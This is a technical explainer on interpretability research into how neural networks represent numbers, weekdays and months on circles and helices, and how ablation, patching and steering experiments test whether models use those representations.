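*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) supports both descriptions of single neurons. Each neuron's input weights have the form b·ρ(x)a, where ρ(x) is the matrix for permutation x, and a and b are fixed vectors. One of the vectors comes from a small set that the matrices only permute, so the values repeat over cosets. Wu and colleagues used their account to write a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network without trying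 every input. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of their S₅ networks, while the earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee.

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* has since proved that, in idealised training of two-layer networks with a quadratic nonlinearity, each neuron almost surely converges to a single irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate) and to rank-one weights, as in the formula b·ρ(x)a. The theorem doesn't require either vector to come from such a small set, so it explains the single peak but not the cosets.

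### Neurons at half a frequency

Even when the residues are in the right order around the circle, some neurons may not fit a whole-number frequency. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* reports that, alongside the usual simple neurons, some networks contain "fine-tuning neurons", whose wave completes half a cycle over the residues after relabelling. These are a small minority of neurons, but by a rough estimate about a quarter of networks trained with modulus 91 contained some.

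Their power leaks into several whole-number frequencies, in proportions that depend on the phase. These are the shares for a large modulus, after relabelling:

| Shape of the half-cycle | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falls from 1 to −1 | 72% | 12% | 5% |
| Rises from 0 to 1 and returns | 95% | 4% | 1% |

The first shape would fail an 85% cutoff although it is a perfect sinusoid, and the second would pass as an ordinary neuron of frequency 1. In one network with modulus 91, the paper describes a group of these neurons with peaks at 42, 35, 28, 21, 14 and 7, from strongest to weakest. A tester counting peaks would record six features. Directly fitting a constant plus a cosine and sine at the half-frequency avoids the problem.

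Failing to detect these neurons may matter little. In the network the paper examined most closely, removing all the neurons in either of two fine-tuning groups barely changed the accuracy.

### The cost of trying many orders

Reordering the inputs can reveal a circle that a plain spectrum hides, but if the order can be chosen freely, some order will always produce a peak, even in noise. For example, arranging a long list of Gaussian noise values so that they rise and fall like a cosine puts about 90% of their variance at frequency 1.

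Small moduli are especially risky. Reordering seven residues can give a neuron up to 120 different top shares, and for a noise neuron an average of about eight of them exceed 85%.

A limited search over orderings is acceptable when the modulus is large. For one neuron with 113 values, trying ten orderings raises the 5% significance threshold from 12% to about 16%, and trying a thousand raises it to about 22%. Both are still far below the shares in trained networks, which exceed 85%. Switching among the 48 generators of the residues modulo 113 does not count as another attempt, because it only moves the peaks to other frequencies.

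Stander and colleagues report that, for each neuron, they searched all 156 subgroups of S₅ or all 1,455 of S₆ and kept the one with the least variance within its cosets. Their score is the sum of the variances within each coset divided by the neuron's total variance, so treating the whole group as one coset gives 1. Most neurons scored below 10⁻⁶, far lower than a search of this size could produce from noise.

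Weak patterns are harder to judge. In *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025) trained a network to compute powers modulo numbers up to 100. They coloured plots of its number embeddings in ten ways, including by parity, lowest prime factor and number of divisors, and saw at most loose clusters. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would have a 40% chance of at least one false positive, so a faint cluster in one plot would be weak evidence of structure.

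The lack of a clear pattern is weak evidence too. Accuracy on the moduli 23, 46, 69 and 92 jumped at the same time, which suggests that the network had learned something common to all four moduli. A discrete logarithm depends on the modulus, so no single ordering by exponent could suit an embedding used for all the moduli.

The safest approach is to derive the order from the task before looking at the spectrum. If the order has to be found by search, the shuffle test must repeat the whole search on every shuffled list and keep the best result each time. The chosen order should then be tested on networks that were not used to choose it. *The Discrete-Log Clock* reports such a check, finding sparse spectra in exponent order for ten primes from 59 to 113. At modulus 113, about 80% of random seeds gave the same result.

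## Testing whether the network uses the circle

A DFT and a probe both measure activations at one point in a network, not what the later layers do with them. If the activations form a perfect circle and we zero every later weight that reads from it, the spectrum and the probe's R² stay the same.

Trained models can contain circles that they don't use. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 arranges the weekdays and the months in circles, in the right order. Yet it correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions about adding days to a weekday and 10 of 144 about adding months, roughly what guessing would give.

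A model can learn a circle of months from ordinary text without doing any arithmetic. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, observe that how often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them. In a 12 × 12 table of these counts, each row is the previous one shifted by one place, and the eigenvectors of any such table are cosines and sines. A word-embedding model that compresses the table keeps the strongest of them. If neighbouring months occur together most often, the strongest non-constant pair is the cosine and sine at k = 1, which place the months on a circle in calendar order.

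Evidence of use has to come from the weights that read the activations, or from changing the activations and watching the output.

### Directions taken from the weights

In the modulus-113 network, only linear maps lie between the 512 neurons and the 113 output scores. Multiplying the weight matrices together gives one table with a row for each candidate answer c and a column for each neuron, and a candidate's score is its row times the activations. (A second path bypasses the neurons, but setting it to zero leaves accuracy unchanged.)

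If the network scores candidates by cos(w(a + b − c)), with w = 2πk/113, the table has to supply one half of this identity and the neurons the other:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) · cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) · sin(wc).

Nanda and colleagues checked the two halves separately. They ran a DFT on the table along the candidates, which splits it into waves in c. Each wave has 512 coefficients, one per neuron, which together form a direction in activation space. The ten directions for the cosine and sine at the five main frequencies reproduce the table with an error below 0.55% of its size.

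A single wave in a + b explains 93% to 98% of the variance in the activations along each of these directions. The wave is the expected one in each case, cos(w(a + b)) along the direction paired with cos(wc) and sin(w(a + b)) along the direction paired with sin(wc).

This is much stronger evidence than the same R² from a fitted probe. A probe has 512 weights that can be adjusted to match the target, while these directions come from the network's own weights and are not fitted to the activations. In a layer of simple neurons divided evenly among five frequencies, a randomly weighted sum of activations would by chance have only about 2% of its variance in the wave in a + b at any one frequency.

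The method also shows what the directions do, since the activations' components along them feed directly into the scores. This works only because no nonlinear step follows. In the middle of a language model, many more layers separate the activations from the answer, so researchers have to intervene on the activations to find out what a direction does.

### Deleting the circle and keeping only the circle

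An ablation removes part of the activations, or everything except that part, and measures how much worse the network performs. Nanda and colleagues measured this by the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right answer. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 113 answers has a loss of ln 113, or 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
| --- | --- |
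| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons with their fitted degree-2 polynomials | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the main frequencies in the scores | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only waves in a + b in the neurons | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

Keeping only the ten directions halves the loss, and removing all other frequencies from the scores lowers it by 70%. Both improvements are small in absolute terms, because the network already gave the right answer a probability of more than 99.9999%. Deleting 502 of the 512 dimensions does no harm, and the small improvement suggests that the deleted parts were acting as noise.

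Removing the ten directions destroys the network's ability to add. The loss is even higher than it would be if every answer had equal probability, so what remains favours wrong answers. The weights make this collapse almost certain, because the output table reads little besides those ten directions. The result therefore mostly confirms the analysis of the weights. The earlier finding that the activations along those directions are waves in the sum was less predictable.

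Deleting frequencies from the scores is a slightly different test, because the scores come after all the computation. A network that had memorised every answer might output a single spike at the correct candidate. A spike contains all 56 frequencies in equal amounts, so deleting one would lower the correct score by less than 2%. In the trained network, deleting any of the five main frequencies clearly harms performance, while deleting any of the other 51 does not. The answer therefore depends on those five frequencies, but this experiment alone could not show where in the network they arise.

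### Moving a weekday round its circle

Ablation shows that a plane matters, but not that the angle within it does. To test the angle, Engels and colleagues moved the activation to another point on the circle and checked whether the answer changed too.

They asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B which day comes a given number of days after a weekday, and which month comes a given number of months after another. Mistral got 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions right, and Llama got 29 and 143. The intervention takes place at the token for the starting day:

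1. Reduce the activations to five principal components and fit a probe for the cosine and sine of the day's angle.
2. Choose a different day and compute its ideal point on the circle from the formula, without running the model on that day.
3. Put that point into the probe's plane, and set everything outside the plane to its average over all prompts.
4. Let the model finish, and compare the scores of the original answer and the new one.

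Each weekday question had six alternative days and each month question had eleven alternative months, which gave 294 weekday interventions and 1,584 month interventions per layer. In early layers, inserting the circle point had almost the same effect as copying the whole activation vector from a prompt with the other day. The effect was clearest for weekdays and faded around layers 15 to 17, where attention copies the day to the final token, so later changes at the original token come too late to affect the answer.

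At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer's natural log probability was on average 2.58 higher than the original's, a difference that makes it about 13 times as probable. Engels and colleagues also used a plane from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. They had found this weekday plane by grouping similar directions, without giving the autoencoder any weekday labels. Fitting the circle inside that plane gave an effect of 2.01.

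The two planes differed much more when the researchers reused them two layers earlier. The autoencoder's plane still had an effect of 2.32, while the probe's plane had almost no effect. The probe had presumably combined the circle with details specific to layer 8, which is a risk when fitting five components to seven days.

In the study, inserting the circle point usually worked better than copying all five principal components, even though those components contain the circle's plane. But the comparison favored the circle intervention, which replaced the other components with their averages. When the researchers copied the five components, they left the others in place, and these still carried information about the original day.

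They replaced the rest of the activation with its average because models can have backup mechanisms that compute the same answer from other information. This makes the test sensitive, but it shows only that the model can find the day from the circle when the circle is all it has, not how much the model relies on the circle in normal operation.

### Between Monday and Tuesday

Engels and colleagues then tried positions that no weekday occupies, at 100 angles and at radii from 0 to 2. In layer 5 of Mistral, the angle largely determined the answer, and they concluded that the model encodes the day in the angle.

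A model that doesn't compute an angle could produce the same picture. Suppose a later layer has seven detectors, one pointing at each day, and the model picks the day whose detector responds most strongly. At radius r and angle θ, the detector for a day at angle θⱼ gives r cos(θ − θⱼ). The strongest response always comes from the day nearest in angle, whatever the radius, so the plane divides into seven slices. The experiment shows that the model uses the plane to identify the day, but seven separate detectors could do this too.

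Natural text gives some evidence of a continuous circle. In layer 30 of Mistral, the activations for "very early on" a given day lie towards the previous day, and the activations for "very late on" that day lie towards the next.

Steering experiments give different results at different depths. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) reports that moving an early-layer activation along the weekday ring changes the model's behaviour little near each day and quickly between days. At layer 28 the change is smoother. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) finds that distances along the curves for weekdays and months approximately match distances between the model's output distributions. Both results could hold if early layers mainly identify the day and later layers prepare a graded set of answers, for example with Tuesday most likely and Monday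 and Wednesday next.

### Replacing activations with a fitted helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum it answered correctly, such as 3 + 63, and then on a second sum with a different first number. In the second run, they replaced the activation at the first number's token with the value that their fitted helix formula gives for 3. They measured how much this raised the score of the first sum's answer, here 66, averaged over 100 pairs of sums.

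As comparisons with the nine-term helix, they inserted the original activation vector, its first nine principal components, the helix without its straight line (the "circle"), and a ninth-degree polynomial. These are the effects at the best layer for each:

| Task | Original vector | Helix | Circle | Principal components | Polynomial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
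| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the original vector's effect and the polynomial recovers 37%. Both have nine terms, but a ninth-degree polynomial cannot fit waves that repeat ten or more times between 0 and 99, so the short periods must account for much of the difference. The straight line adds little to the circle.

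The principal components are a demanding comparison because they capture more of the activations' variance than any other nine directions. The helix still does better on addition and subtraction, so the model relies more on the periodic part than we would expect from its share of the variance. The principal components do better on division, multiplication and the equation, so the helix leaves out something the model uses in those cases.

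Two controls rule out the possibility that the helix works only because it is a flexible fit. When Kantamneni and Tegmark shuffled the numbers before fitting, inserting the resulting helix had no meaningful effect. When they fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and inserted its values for the other 20%, it still beat the principal components. They also found that deleting only the helix's directions from the activation vector did about as much damage as deleting the whole vector.

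A circle is also a sensible choice for a model with noisy activations. A straight line fits GPT-J's number representations with R² = 0.997. But for sums below 100, adding two numbers by adding their positions on that line gives the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J is right more than 80% of the time.

The evidence is weaker for the later steps of the computation. At GPT-J's final token, a helix in a + b fits the activations well. At some layers, inserting its nine terms works better than inserting 27 principal components. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 seem to build this helix, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 seem to read it. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that turns waves in a and b into waves in a + b. They call the whole process the Clock algorithm based on its inputs and outputs. The helix in a + b worked less well in Llama-3.1-8B, and they suspected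 that this model adds differently.

### A month circle that the addition does not use

Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B represents the months on a circle but answers "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 in base 10 and converting the sum to a month. Rotating around the circle would give the same answer, so distinguishing the two methods requires experiments in which they would produce different results.

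The researchers first used distributed alignment search to locate the addition. This method trains a small set of directions so that copying the activations along them from one prompt to another changes the answer in a predicted way. For example, if the directions hold the starting month, copying those activations from a question about October into "two months after April" should produce December. The researchers trained on 3,584 pairs of prompts and tested on another 512.

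At the final token, just before the neurons of layer 18, this worked for the starting item and the offset in 93% to 99% of tests with months, weekdays and hours. Just after those neurons, the success rate for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, while directions for the answer now worked in 85% to 98% of tests. The neurons of layer 18 therefore do much of the combining of the starting item and the offset, several layers before the probes could reliably find a circle for the answer.

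The two accounts differ on whether layer 18 produces the same result for sums of 3 and 15, which are the same point on a circle of months but different numbers in base 10. The researchers copied the answer directions from month questions into ordinary addition prompts, and the model output the full sum in over 60% of cases. "Six months after August" gave 14, or sometimes 114, and sums of 3 and 15 stayed distinct. The model never output a month. The procedure often produced the right sum even when the model had answered the month question wrongly, as with 30 for "twenty months after October".

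Copying in the other direction also worked. Activations from "6+8=" made the model answer month questions with February. The success rate was close to the model's normal accuracy for months and at least 40% for weekdays and hours. The researchers had trained the directions on each task separately, so the training could not have fitted the directions to transfer sums between tasks.

The model's mistakes without patching also suggest that it doesn't add months by rotation. A circle has no first month, so rotation should make "three months after November" as easy as "three months after June". With offsets up to twelve, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered all 66 questions where the month's number plus the offset was at most 12, but only about two thirds of the other 78. This evidence is weaker than the patching results because it may depend on the prompt. Llama 3 8B, a closely related model, missed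 only one month question in the experiments by Engels and colleagues, who used different wording and counted only the scores of valid months.

Weekdays fit the account less well. The sums came out four too high, as if Monday were number 5. In a later experiment, the researchers got the most consistent results by counting Saturday as 0. They say they do not understand how the model numbers the days, and choosing the numbering after seeing the results weakens the weekday evidence.

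These findings are compatible with the earlier weekday experiments. Engels and colleagues changed the circle at the input token and showed that later layers read the day from it, but not that those layers add by rotating it. They also found a clear circle for the answer at layer 25 of Mistral, after subtracting everything that the starting day and the offset could explain separately, and suggested a trigonometric algorithm. But a circle that appears so late could equally result from converting a number back into a weekday. The studies used different models, so Mistral may also work differently.

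### Twenty-eight neurons

Feucht and colleagues then looked for the neurons that write the sum. Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the total, had output weights lying largely within the learned directions for addition. They set these neurons to zero in one run and all the other neurons in the layer to zero in another.

| Task (offsets within one cycle) | Intact | 28 neurons zeroed | All others in layer 18 zeroed | Guessing |
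| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |

The last experiment is a control for the first. Zeroing neurons can disrupt a model regardless of their function, but zeroing more than 99% of layer 18 lowers accuracy on addition by only nine points. Because every other layer was intact, the 86% means that the 28 neurons provide most of layer 18's contribution, not that they can add on their own. Most of the new errors came from large operands, so the selection may have missed neurons with long periods.

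The pattern did not hold in one case, when the researchers reworded the hours question as one about a flight. Accuracy was initially 39%. It fell to 23% without the 28 neurons and to 20% with only those neurons, so other neurons in the layer mattered just as much for that wording.

The neurons fall into six groups, one for each decimal period that the Fourier probes recovered. Each group fires periodically as the sum changes, and its output weights point into the probes' plane for the same period. Unlike GPT-J's neurons, each of Llama's multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, with a nonlinearity applied to one of them, so it can supply the products that the angle-sum identities require. In 17 of the 28 neurons for the hours task, one factor depends mainly on the starting hour and the other mainly on the offset.

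Zeroing the only two period-2 neurons moved probability from the right answer to its immediate neighbours, which have the wrong parity. This is the error one would expect if the network lost the distinction between odd and even but kept the longer periods.

### Steering at ten times the natural size

The most direct way to test whether the network uses the decimal circles is to rotate its activations around them. Feucht and colleagues took the probes they had trained on addition and applied them to the other tasks at layer 18. For each period, they measured the activation's distance r from the centre of the circle, then moved the activation to the angle of a chosen sum. If the network uses the circles, steering a question whose sum is 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June.

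Averaged over prompts, the answers followed the target in all four tasks. But the researchers had to place the new point 10r from the circle's center. This moves the activation by 9r to 11r, although two points on the original circle are never more than 2r apart. Results also varied between prompts. Steering worked for most targets with "seven months after January" but largely failed with "three months after January".

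The result shows that these directions can control the answer. If the circles alone determined the sum, we would expect turning a circle of natural size to control it too, but the result does not show this. The experiment doesn't distinguish between several possible reasons for the shortfall.

- The original operands remain at the final token, and later layers may use them to rebuild the original sum.
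- The sum may also exist in directions that the probes missed.
- The edit may be aimed slightly wrong, because a probe's weights are not the same as the directions in which the wave lies.

The last problem can be severe. In the earlier two-neuron example, the probe's weights are 1 and −10, and only neuron 1 has the wave. An edit along those weights that raises the probe's output by 1 raises neuron 1 by just 0.01. The mismatch is probably much milder in Llama, since the probes overlapped substantially with the directions from distributed alignment search.

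Goodfire acknowledges the enlargement in a footnote and calls the story "compelling, but incomplete". The digit edits by Levy and Geva have the same weakness, since they had to be scaled up by a factor of 19. However, the case for base-10 addition in Llama does not depend on the steering, because the patching between tasks used activations that the model had produced on other prompts, at their natural size.

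### Effects that the network would not produce itself

Patching natural activations has its own problem when it copies only some directions. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) demonstrates it with a network of three hidden neurons. In a version of that network with numbers, neurons 1 and 3 both copy the input x, and neuron 2 is always zero. The output is twice neuron 2 plus neuron 3, so neuron 1 has no effect on the output.

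Suppose x is 4, and we patch in activations from a run with x = 6, but only along the direction in which neurons 1 and 2 rise equally. Between the two runs, neuron 1 rises by 2 and neuron 2 doesn't change. The part of this change along the chosen direction is a rise of 1 in each neuron. Neuron 2 therefore becomes 1 and the output becomes 2 + 4 = 6, which matches the run with x = 6 even though the patch hasn't found where the network stores x. The patch used the variation in neuron 1, which has no effect on the output, to change neuron 2, which affects the output but doesn't normally vary.

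Copying the full activations of both neurons reveals the illusion, since neuron 2 stays at zero and the output stays at 4. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case from a real model in which patching one direction in a layer of neurons reduced the measured preference for the right answer by 46.7%, while patching the layer's entire output slightly increased it. The paper also notes that an edit like this may be no larger than the natural difference between two prompts, so checking its size is not enough to detect the illusion.

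The comparison supports part of the account of layer 18. When Feucht and colleagues copied the entire activation vector at the final token, the answer transferred from about layer 18 onwards. Copying it at layer 15 transferred the offset in 81% of weekday tests. They could not check the starting day or month this way at the final token, because the offset arrives there first and a full copy always transfers both. The learned directions for the starting item are therefore less well supported than those for the answer.

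Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention push activations away from anything the model normally produces. The shift is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can also activate a pathway that the model never uses and still yield the expected answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that this is hard to test for in a real network, where nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed for the right reason.

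Backup mechanisms cause the opposite error. If a model stores the sum both on a circle and in some other form, deleting the circle may have no effect even though the model normally uses it. Inserting either form while averaging out everything else may then work perfectly. Running both tests narrows the possibilities. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran both for GPT-J's operands, and Nanda and colleagues did so for the modulus-113 network. For Llama's decimal circles, the deletion experiments removed neurons instead of the circles' planes, so they show that those neurons are needed, but not that every component of their output is needed.

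Most effects in language models are also partial, and a raw change in score doesn't show how partial. Dividing that change by the effect of copying the whole vector at the same place expresses it as a fraction of the full effect. A value above 100% needs explaining too. For *a* modulo 2, GPT-J's fitted circle had a larger effect than the original activations (1.12 against 0.98), perhaps because the formula leaves out noise that the real activations contain.
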